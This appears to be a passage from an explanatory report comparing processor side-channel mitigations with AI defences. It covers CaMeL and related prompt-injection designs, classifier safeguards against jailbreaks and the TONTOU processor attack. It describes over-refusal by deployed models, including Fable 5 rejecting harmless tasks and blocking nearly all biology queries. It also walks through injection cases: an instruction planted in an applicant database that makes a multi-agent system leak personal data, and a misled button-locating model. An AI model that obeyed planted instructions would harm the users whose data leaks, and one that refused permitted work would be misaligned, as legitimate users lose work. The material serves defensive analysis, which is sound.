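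Google had planned site isolation as a defence against ordinary browser bugs before anyone knew about Spectre. Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site get at another's pages, and site isolation protects against those too. A major advantage of containment is that it depends much less than a filter does on knowing how the attacker will get in.

Site isolation increased the number of processes by about half for the heaviest users, but each process was smaller, so Chrome's total memory use rose by only 9% to 13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to start appearing. Chrome could then remove the Spectre protections from its JavaScript compiler and recover some speed. On phones, which have less memory, Chrome at first isolated only the sites where users enter passwords, according to the Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

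Site isolation leaves some data exposed. Chrome treats all addresses under one registered domain as a single site, so a company's webmail and its public forum may share a process. Images, video and scripts that a page embeds from other sites also enter that page's process. Site isolation does not stop attacks that cross from one process to another or into the kernel. It relies on the operating system and the hardware to prevent those, so page-table isolation and the microcode updates are still necessary.

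For some companies, running a separate process for each customer would take too many computing resources. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code close to their users, puts scripts from up to 2,000 customers in one process. In *Dynamic Process Isolation*, Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021) used Spectre to leak 120 bits per hour on Workers, enough to steal a typical encryption key in a little over an hour. Their solution is to watch for signs of a Spectre attack and move only suspicious scripts into their own processes. The detector wrongly flagged 0.61% of scripts, but those scripts keep running, only less efficiently. Because a false alarm leads to isolation instead of a block, the detector can flag scripts much more readily. However, this approach does not contain attacks that the detector misses.

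### Why agents are harder to contain than websites

Site isolation caused fairly little disruption because websites had never had permission to read one another's private data, and Chrome was only enforcing that rule more strongly. No such rule exists for an AI assistant, which people may want because it combines a stranger's email with their own files. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, by a browser security specialist at Microsoft, points out that an agent without access to the user's data and passwords could do little damage, but also couldn't book a restaurant and email a reminder to the user's wife.

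The developer therefore has to choose which combinations of data and actions to allow. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs for agents that do less.

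| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the design rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | Any task in which the model has to read what comes back |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an email | Tasks in which the text determines the next step |
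| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified | Tasks that need free-form information from the documents |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt whatever the reading model writes | Tasks in which the text should supply new instructions |
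| Code-then-execute | As in the dual LLM design, but the plan is a computer program | Corrupt whatever the reading model writes | Tasks that the model can't program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the action the model takes first | Answers that depend on the exact wording of the request |

Map-reduce limits what an attack can do by restricting what a model can output after reading untrusted data. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, an instruction in any file could make it send something else. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice", a malicious file can at worst get itself sent to the accounts department, which an attacker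 could also achieve by writing a fake invoice.

### CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's dual LLM design.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. A planning model receives this request but not the calendar. It writes a short program that fetches the calendar, passes it to a second model to tidy up, and emails the result to the boss. The second model reads the calendar but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each action, the software checks this record against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to see it.

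CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan. If someone puts an instruction in a calendar entry, the planning model never reads it. The text may still determine which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, and it may change the contents of the email to the boss. The policies are meant to limit the harm from such changes.

The guarantee depends on the user's own request being safe, which it isn't if the user has pasted in an attacker's text. It also depends on an accurate record of where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension that checks plans before they run, handles calendar events whose descriptions may come from the user or from somebody else. The system generally can't determine the source when it makes the plan, so CaMeLoT treats uncertain data as untrusted. This is the safe choice, but it will sometimes restrict the use of text the user wrote.

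Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in it, one of which leaks information through errors that an attacker deliberately causes. As with Spectre, the program can follow all its official rules and still leak information through a by-product of running.

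### How much CaMeL can still do

CaMeL's test results range from very good to useless, depending mostly on whether the agent can plan the tasks in advance. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the original test on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They also report that there were no successful injections of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop.

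However, *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of those 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require this. In these, the agent comes across legitimate instructions as it works, such as a checkout page telling it to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models they focused on. No attacks succeeded either, but that means little when the agent completes no tasks.

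Neither test shows how often real users would run into the problem, since one set of tasks has almost no surprises and the other has them in every task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a result between these two, from five models on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among specialist agents. Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Better models evidently write better plans, so this loss may keep shrinking. But no model can plan for an instruction on a page it hasn't read, so the difficulty Li and colleagues identified probably won't disappear as models improve.

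Someone also has to write the policies. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of a test on Li and colleagues' tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks.

### Two ways round a fixed plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that searched the database and the coordinating agent both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator included the search results in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planning model processed the attacker's text as part of a trusted request. The agent then sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the right colleague.

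The team proved that any such hierarchy of agents has this problem if one of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents can freely include results in their requests to each other. Their solution resembles the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection. Each agent sends its request and the data separately, and the receiving agent's planning model receives only the request. This lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

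In a separate test with 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new method. The results are encouraging, but the attacks were weak, and one model, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without CaMeL.

The other failure affects agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack on a version of CaMeL for such agents. The attack leaves the planning model's plan unchanged, but text on the page misleads the model that locates buttons, so the agent can carry out the right step on the wrong button. A fixed plan protects much less when untrusted text determines what each step does.

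### Dropping to the author's privileges

A simpler rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, and David C recommends it in the NCSC's post. A company wouldn't let a random member of the public use its internal tools, so a model reading an email from a member of the public shouldn't be able to use them either.

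The reasoning is that developers should expect an injection to do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the model has only tools the attacker already has, a successful injection gains the attacker almost nothing. Developers can apply the rule without a detector or a plan. It is close to Dongol's condition that an agent give up its risky tools once it reads untrusted text.

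It is hard to know whose text the model is reading. A trusted colleague may forward an outsider's email, and a respectable website may carry comments from anyone. In such cases the model should have only the privileges of the least trusted contributor. This restriction has to last as long as the text can influence the model, including through notes the agent saves and reads later. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specifies how to label sources.

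They also tested a related system called Progent, which checks each action against rules about what the current task needs. With a small open model, Progent reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. An attack they wrote to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, whereas adaptive attacks broke most of the filters and trained models that Nasr and colleagues examined. But Narisetty's team tried just one hand-written attack, and it may have been a bad one. They mainly object that containment systems have been tested almost entirely with fixed attacks, just as filters once were.

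### What companies have deployed

Google has extended Chrome's separation of websites to the browser's AI agent, which can interact only with sites relevant to its task. A second model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. According to 9to5Google, this model receives only a description of the action, not the web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Restricting the agent to relevant sites should stop a recipe page from sending it to the user's bank. The restriction can't help much when the malicious text is on a site the task requires, such as in a review on a shopping site.

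OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT removes permissions more bluntly. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI) describes it as an optional setting for higher-risk users. It limits or disables features that an attacker could use to extract data, such as web browsing (eWeek, *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, 2026). OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June (Chowdhry, *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*, 2026).

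Willison has long argued that an injection can steal data only if an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Willison (2026) thinks the last of these is by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful, and likes that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts it with fixed rules that persuasive text can't override. Willison also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. This seems right, and it means most users have the weaker protection. CyberSensus' *OpenAI Closes the Exits* notes that, even for Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's documentation doesn't guarantee that data can't leak.

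### Asking a person first

Many systems, including CaMeL, fall back on human approval when an agent needs to do something that their rules forbid. If the user has to confirm every consequential action, an injection alone can't make the agent send an email. Approval also lets an agent act on what a stranger's text says, which fixed plans and dropped privileges prevent.

The protection depends on the user's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A non-programmer can't judge whether a computer command is safe, and someone listening to an assistant on a smartwatch can't easily review a long email. Even a careful user may miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display. Narisetty and colleagues add that when a person must approve actions, attackers can try to deceive that person as well as the model.

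Frequent requests for confirmation make all of this worse, and agents may need to make many of them. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents often stopped to ask before acting, for example before fetching a login code from the user's email. The team had to tell the agents to carry on without asking. A real user who faced those requests all day might well start approving them without reading them.

Developers can reduce the burden by asking fewer and better questions. "Send the contents of this file to this person, who has never had access to it?" is much easier to answer sensibly than "Allow this action?", but the software can ask it only if it has tracked where the data came from. So approval probably works best as an addition to a system like CaMeL rather than a substitute for it.

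### An email assistant, restricted step by step

Suppose an assistant can read a user's inbox, search all her files and send messages to anyone. She asks it to answer a customer's email with information from her files. If the email contains an injected instruction, that instruction could make the assistant find confidential contracts and send them to any address.

**Fixing the plan.** The developer first makes the assistant commit to a plan before it opens the email. The plan is to read the message, search for the information requested and reply to the sender. The assistant loses permission to do anything else or to write to anyone else. But the sender is the attacker, so the approved plan already includes a search of the files and a message to the attacker. An injected instruction could still change what the assistant searches for and make it put part of a contract in the reply. The user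 also can no longer say "deal with whatever this email asks", because the assistant can't plan steps it doesn't know about yet.

**Checking where the data came from.** Next, the developer adds a policy that the contents of a file may go only to people who already have access to it, so the assistant can no longer send the contract. The injection could still change the wording of the reply, perhaps to promise a refund in the user's name. The user also loses answers based on files she hasn't shared with the customer, which may be most of the useful ones.

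**Dropping privileges.** A more cautious developer could apply David C's rule. The customer can't search the user's files or send messages from her account, so the assistant loses both permissions while it handles the customer's email. It can only summarise the email and draft a reply that contains nothing private. An injection could still distort the summary, for example by making it omit a deadline or give false payment details. The user also has to find and send the information herself, which is the work she wanted the assistant to do.

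The developer could then restore both permissions but require the user to approve each search and each message. An injection would then succeed only if she approved something she shouldn't. She would probably notice a contract in a reply about delivery times, but she might miss one wrong figure in a long message. She also couldn't leave the assistant to work through her inbox on its own.

For an ordinary office, the best compromise is probably a fixed plan and a policy on shared files, with approval only for messages the policy would block and for replies that commit the user to something. Someone whose files would be very valuable to an attacker, such as a journalist with confidential sources, has good reason to accept dropped privileges and do more of the work themselves.

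### Why containment does less against jailbreaks

Each of these restrictions separates the attacker from something they want, such as a file or the use of someone's account. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user and wants the model's answer. Reducing the model's privileges to those of the text's author has no effect, because the author is the user. A fixed plan doesn't help when the attacker wrote the request behind it, and asking the user to approve the result doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

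Narisetty and colleagues also note that controls on actions don't stop an injection in a document from producing a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms from their aims.

Containment still works against jailbreaks in narrow products. A customer service bot that can only choose from prepared replies cannot explain how to make a weapon. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also give the example of a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. The system can turn the request into a database search and then delete the customer's words, so that the model writes its quote from the search results alone. Limits on tools also help when someone jailbreaks an agent to do harm, such as attacking other computers.

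A general-purpose chatbot can't work this way, because people ask it questions its developer never anticipated. The closest equivalent of moving secrets into another process would be to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. But much of that knowledge also has legitimate uses, and leaving it out would also deny it to people such as doctors asking about poisons.

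## Measuring and paying for the defences

Defences against a design-level weakness impose overhead every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Processor mitigations and language model safeguards both use computing time, and the safeguards also turn away some legitimate users. A single figure for the total overhead is not much help to the company running the defences, because one mitigation may account for most of it and another for almost none.

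### Switching mitigations off one at a time

The simplest way to measure how much a mitigation slows a machine is to run the same work on it with and without the mitigation. Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022) did this at MIT in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, and Behrens's thesis gives a fuller account. The team tested eight processors, five from Intel and three from AMD, with designs dating from 2014 to 2021. On each one they ran benchmarks under Linux with its default mitigations, then switched the mitigations off one after another and reran the benchmarks each time. The speed gained at each step was the slowdown caused by the mitigation they had just removed. They switched off Firefox's own mitigations in its settings.

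The researchers compared each machine only with itself, because the processors also differed in clock speed, memory and number of cores. Even on one machine, scores varied by a couple of per cent between identical runs, which was often as much as the slowdown they were trying to measure. They therefore repeated each test until the average was precise enough. A small weakness of the method is that if two mitigations do some of the same work, the slowdown attributed to each depends on which is removed first.

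LEBench is a benchmark made up almost entirely of requests for operating system services, such as creating a process or reading a file. The default mitigations slowed it by more than 30% on older Intel chips but by less than 3% on the newest.

Two mitigations account for most of the difference. Page-table isolation, the defence against Meltdown, added about 10% overhead by itself. Swapping the page tables took about 200 clock cycles on entry to the kernel and another 200 on exit, while the instruction that enters the kernel took fewer than 50. The second mitigation clears the processor's internal buffers to stop microarchitectural data sampling, and took about 500 cycles each time the kernel returned control to a program. Neither the newest Intel chips nor any of the AMD chips need these mitigations.

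### Why the browser stayed slow

Octane 2 measures how fast a browser runs JavaScript. The mitigations lowered Firefox's scores by roughly 20%, with a range of 15% to 25%, and the drop was no smaller on the newest processors than on the oldest.

Browsers depend on a different set of mitigations. Firefox adds an instruction before every access to a list so that the processor can't read past the end when it guesses wrong, and this reduced performance by about 4%. A similar check on the type of each object reduced it by about 6%. These two measures and some smaller ones against the first version of Spectre accounted for around half of the total slowdown. Much of the rest came from a processor setting called Speculative Store Bypass Disable, which blocks Spectre variant 4. None of the eight processors had a hardware fix for either attack.

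So the slowdown shrank only where chip makers had removed the underlying weakness. Most of the mitigations did not get much faster. The main exception was wiping the record of branch destinations, which took more than 5,000 cycles on the oldest Intel chip and 836 on the newest server chip.

Chrome avoided some of this loss through site isolation, which costs memory instead.

The defences hardly slowed many kinds of work. Three programs that mostly calculate and seldom call the operating system usually ran within 0.5% of their unprotected speed. Virtual machines showed no clear slowdown. The fix for an attack called LazyFP made some programs faster, because the shortcut it replaced had become slower than doing the work in full.

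### From a percentage to a number of machines

Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, all fully loaded, and a mitigation makes every job take 30% longer. The company then needs 1,000 × 1.30 = 1,300 servers to do the same work each day. If jobs take 20% longer it needs 1,200, and if they take 3% longer it needs 1,030. For work like LEBench, moving from the older Intel chips to the newest would save about 270 servers, even if the new chips were no faster in other ways.

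The browser result is a fall in score rather than a rise in time, so it needs converting first. If the score measures work per second, a 20% fall means each job takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long, and the company needs 1,250 machines.

Few servers spend all their time calling the operating system. If a job spends a fifth of its time on those calls, and the mitigations only make the calls take 30% longer, the whole job takes 6% longer, and a company that ran it on 1,000 machines now needs 1,060. A company with spare capacity may need no new machines.

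### Who paid, and who chose the defaults

People who already owned the machines bore most of the burden of the processor mitigations. They lost speed they had paid for, and could get it back safely only by buying new processors or by showing that they didn't need the protection.

Linux developers made much of the choice of mitigations for users by setting defaults, weighing how much each one slowed the system against the danger of the attack. They turned page-table isolation on by default. They rejected Intel's original control on branch prediction as a default because resetting it on every entry to the kernel was too slow, and used retpolines until newer chips offered a faster version of the control. They also left on hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once, although full protection against data sampling attacks on vulnerable chips requires turning it off.

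Speculative Store Bypass Disable is the clearest example of the trade-off. When Behrens forced it on for the calculating programs, it slowed one of them by as much as 34%, and the slowdown was getting worse on newer chips. All the default mitigations together slowed that program by well under 1%. The attack that the setting blocks is also hard to carry out, so Linux applied the setting only to programs that opted in.

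Firefox got the setting because it used a Linux sandboxing feature that switched it on automatically. In January 2022, Linux 5.16 stopped doing this. Mozilla could still have turned the protection on in Firefox, but had not done so when Behrens finished the thesis. Behrens suggested that if Mozilla left things that way, perhaps the protection had never been necessary. Leaving it off could equally mean that nobody wanted to accept the slowdown.

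Even cloud providers, which have the most to protect, found that full protection slowed their systems too much. In the talk *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, Google engineers Shahid and Weisse (2022) said that completely protecting virtual machines from their neighbours meant flushing several buffers very often and halting neighbouring cores. They called the performance loss "unacceptable in realistic scenarios".

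### Choosing mitigations by type of attacker

Administrators could always turn off individual Linux mitigations, but they had to know which ones they could safely disable. By 2024 there were more than a dozen options for x86 processors (the family that Intel and AMD make), and "it takes a security expert to understand them all", according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Attack vector controls for speculation mitigations* (2024). AMD's slides for that talk, *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024), proposed asking administrators how they use the machine instead of which mitigations they want. Linus Torvalds merged code for this approach into Linux 6.17 on 30 July 2025 (*History log*).

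The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* describes five kinds of attack that an administrator can choose to defend against or ignore.

| Attack | Default | When to consider turning protection off |
|---|---|---|
| A program attacks the kernel | On | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| A program attacks another program | On | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| A virtual machine attacks its host | On where Linux can host virtual machines | All the virtual machines are trusted |
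| A virtual machine attacks another | On where Linux can host virtual machines | All are trusted, or there is only one |
| Code attacks its neighbour on the same core | Partly on, with hyperthreading left running | Untrusted code never shares a core |

A company that runs only its own software can now recover some speed without studying every bug. When somebody discovers a new attack, Linux developers add it to the right categories, so the administrator's existing choice covers the new attack too. The categories aren't fully independent. The kernel's memory map covers everyone's data, so protecting programs from one another also requires protecting the kernel. The choice can also stop being suitable if, for example, the company starts running customers' code on a server it had set up only for its own software.

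Like over-cautious administrators, compilers add unnecessary defences when they protect code that would never leak. In *Beyond Over-Protection*, Marinaro, Buiras and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that speculative load hardening slows most large applications by about 30%, and that putting a barrier at every branch or memory read adds around 440%. They tested programs on two Arm processors and found that most of the hardening was unnecessary on those chips, but also confirmed that it missed one kind of leak. Removing protection based on such tests makes programs faster, but the tests may have missed a leak.

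### The costs of safeguarding a language model

For a language model, computing time is only one of the costs:

- **Extra computing:** a classifier has to process text that the main model also processes.
- **Delay:** the user waits if a check has to finish before an answer appears or an agent acts.
- **False refusals:** some legitimate requests get blocked.
- **Lost tasks:** a restricted agent can't finish some jobs, as with CaMeL on tasks that need a change of plan.
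- **Staff time:** people write the rules, test them and deal with complaints.

Defences may also reduce customers' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks.

A company can buy more servers to make up for the extra computing a defence needs, but that doesn't help a chemist whose question the system refuses, so these effects can't be combined into one number.

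### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a deployed type of safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase is about 19 conversations, so the figure is rough.

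About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in enough detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product close to useless. The low-overhead version guarded only against chemical weapons and was tested only against automated attacks. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject matter, false refusals were about 1.74%. The 2025 results therefore don't show that one system had low overhead and could also resist determined human attackers.

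Anthropic paid out $95,000 during the human testing, or about $20 per estimated hour, not counting its own staff's time. To limit delay, the team designed the output classifier to score an answer as the model writes it, so the user can start reading immediately. The system cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares an implementation of the older design with three successors. A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

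| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

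The 3.5% figure is a share of the older design's cost, not the model's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the safeguard adds about 1% to the cost of Claude Opus 4.0.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from changing the first check. In the two-classifier system, the small classifier screened all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the computation. The production system replaces it with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the main model already produces. The probe adds almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

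In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the production system refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it. Anthropic's announcement reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different measurements.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, made around 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four. Even if the rate had not changed, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The payments and questions also changed between some of the tests. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model.

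### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 10 million legitimate requests a day, and a new safeguard raises its false refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The service would wrongly refuse 10,000,000 × 0.0038 = 38,000 more requests a day. If its overall false refusal rate were 0.05%, it would wrongly refuse 5,000 requests a day in total.

If the service already refused 1% of legitimate requests, or 100,000 a day, a 0.38% rise in refusals would add only 380 a day, while a rise of 0.38 percentage points would add 38,000.

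The average also hides differences between groups of users. Suppose 100,000 of the requests are about chemistry, and all the extra refusals fall on them. More than a third of the chemists' requests would fail, while other users would see no change. This is an extreme case, but Sharma and colleagues did find that false refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. A developer should measure refusals separately for each group of users likely to run into the safeguard.

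### One model with two sets of safeguards

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the safeguards cautious. They passed requests on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session may contain many requests and the new safeguards covered more topics.

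InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch story, quotes the security professional Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said that Fable rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. Another security professional, Matt Suiche of the start-up Tolmo, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model, but he still thought it right to start with strict rules and loosen them later.

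The safeguards affected biologists more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August it released a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Most ordinary health questions now get through, but professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still goes to the weaker model.

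In September, Anthropic published a comparison similar to the MIT experiment. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos is available only to vetted partners. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports their scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened.

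None of the listed subjects is cybersecurity, so the lost 5.1 points look like the effect of false alarms. The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because it amounts to only three or four tasks and each score has a standard error of about two points. Anthropic also said that the test used an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, and that the new version produced 60% fewer false alarms. Reporting the safeguarded model's score is still good practice, because most customers can buy only that version, so its score is more useful to them than the score without safeguards.

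Fable 5.1's price doesn't show what its safeguards cost. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the base price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with no separate charge for classifiers.

### When people turn a defence off

There is no particular slowdown at which people give up on a defence. Linux kept page-table isolation on by default although it slowed some work by about 10%, and left Speculative Store Bypass Disable off for most programs because it could slow them by up to 34%. But Meltdown, which page-table isolation defends against, was also the easier attack to carry out. People seem most likely to drop a defence when they notice the slowdown every day, doubt that anyone will attack them, and can easily turn the defence off.

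Users of a hosted model usually can't turn off its jailbreak safeguards. Those bothered by refusals can reword the request, accept the weaker model's answer or go to a competitor. Vetted access gives some of them another option. It resembles the way Linux lets users choose protections by type of attacker, since the protection depends on who is likely to be using the system.

Whether users should be able to turn off a protection depends on who could be harmed without it. Server owners who turn off Spectre protection mostly risk their own data, so it makes sense to let them decide. A developer has good reason to keep control of a safeguard against biological weapons, because turning it off puts other people at risk. Prompt injection falls between these cases. The victim is often the user, which supports optional protection such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, but an assistant that reads a company's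 files may also leak information about people who never chose the setting.

### Whether redesign brings the cost down

New hardware nearly eliminated the slowdown caused by Meltdown defences, but only for people who bought it. For everyone else, Behrens designed WARD, an experimental operating system that keeps other programs' secrets out of the kernel's memory map while it handles most requests. With no secrets there to leak, WARD can skip many of the mitigations that slow the system down. On an older Intel chip, standard mitigations slowed `git status`, a common programmers' command, by 24.6%, and WARD cut the slowdown to 11.2%.

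WARD used some extra memory and needed changes throughout a small research kernel. Making similar changes to Linux would be far harder. Shahid and Weisse's proposal at Google, address space isolation, also changes how the system manages memory so that it needs fewer mitigations. In 2022, two years after they first presented it, they were still arguing for adding it to Linux.

Anthropic reduced the extra computing its classifiers need from 23.7% to about 1% in a year. A fleet of 1,000 fully loaded servers would now need about 10 extra machines instead of 237. The company could move this quickly because it controls both the model and the servers, and customers didn't have to replace anything.

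Intel recovered performance by removing the cause of Meltdown, whereas Anthropic only made its check more efficient, and the model still needs checking. False refusals can also rise again as models improve. Five months after Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology queries on Fable 5 because the model could give much more help to someone making a weapon. Anthropic took about two months to undo most of that. People who use these models for sensitive but legitimate work should probably expect false refusals to fall between major releases and jump again when a much more capable model arrives.

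## Deciding which risk to accept and saying so

Mitigations and containment reduce the risk from a design-level weakness without removing it. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk, add more defences or drop the feature. Companies often accept a residual risk just by shipping the product, without recording what the risk was or who agreed to it.

Anyone who accepts a residual risk should be able to say who could attack, what the attacker would gain, how often an attack is likely to succeed, who would bear the loss and who approved the decision. In August 2026, chip makers faced these questions about a new attack on processors and reached different decisions.

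### What Trujillo and Yan's attack achieved

Trujillo and Yan attacked the defences against the second version of Spectre. They call this kind of attack TONTOU, for "time-of-neutralization to time-of-use", after the gap between cleaning the branch records and using them.

The attacker needs to run a program on the victim's machine but needs no special privileges, so The Hacker News (2026) says the risk is mainly to shared systems. In the full demonstration, on an AMD Zen 2 chip, the program first had to find the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomises. According to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, this worked in all ten tries and took about nine minutes each time.

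The program could then read kernel memory with about 92% accuracy, but only at five bytes per second. Copying 16 gigabytes at that speed would take more than 90 years, so an attacker has to know what to look for. Trujillo and Yan got the password hashes in half of their attempts, but hashes are only scrambled passwords. An attacker would still have to guess the originals, which is much easier for weak passwords than for strong ones.

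The results on other chips were weaker. To leak anything, the attack must first make the kernel mispredict. It succeeded in doing so 0.75% of the time on the Zen 2 chip, 0.22% on a recent Intel chip and 0.037% on an older Intel chip. It never succeeded on Zen 4, a newer AMD chip. Trujillo and Yan did not steal any data on an Intel machine, which would also have required a suitable fragment of leaky code in the kernel. But they told The Hacker News that they believe a full attack on Intel is possible, because other researchers have found such fragments.

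### AMD patched the flaw and Intel did not

Trujillo and Yan notified AMD and Intel in early February and Linux's maintainers in March. They also worked with AMD to warn cloud providers, many of which had learned about the original Spectre from the news. Two AMD engineers wrote a fix for Linux, dated 2 June.

AMD's bulletin *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (6 August 2026) lists the company's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected. This was cautious, since AMD acknowledges that nobody had demonstrated the attack on Zen 3 or Zen 4. AMD attributes the problem to how Linux implemented the defence.

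The bulletin gives no patch, kernel version or CVE number, so an administrator could learn from it that a machine was affected but not how to check whether it was protected. Red Hat's *Bug 2508363 (CVE-2026-68480)* (2026) gives the CVE number, rates the flaw as high severity and links to an update for Red Hat's customers.

Intel decided it didn't need to do anything more. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026), an announcement dated 10 August, gives two reasons. Intel considers the behaviour related to older attacks that its existing guidance covers, and it "has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on Intel processors". Intel still paid the researchers a discretionary bonus. Arm also considered its existing guidance sufficient. It told The Hacker News that some of its chips might show aspects of the behaviour, but that an attacker would not get direct control over the processor's predictions.

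AMD's and Intel's decisions conflict less than they seem to, because AMD faced a working attack that stole data and Intel didn't. The attack may also be harder to fix on Intel's chips. It relies on interrupts, in which the processor briefly leaves its current work to handle something like a timer. One remedy is to clean the branch records again after each interrupt. MIT News reports that this looks workable on AMD chips but could make the attack more reliable on Intel ones, although newer Intel chips have an instruction that seems to help. Blocking interrupts during the gap would probably slow machines down too much.

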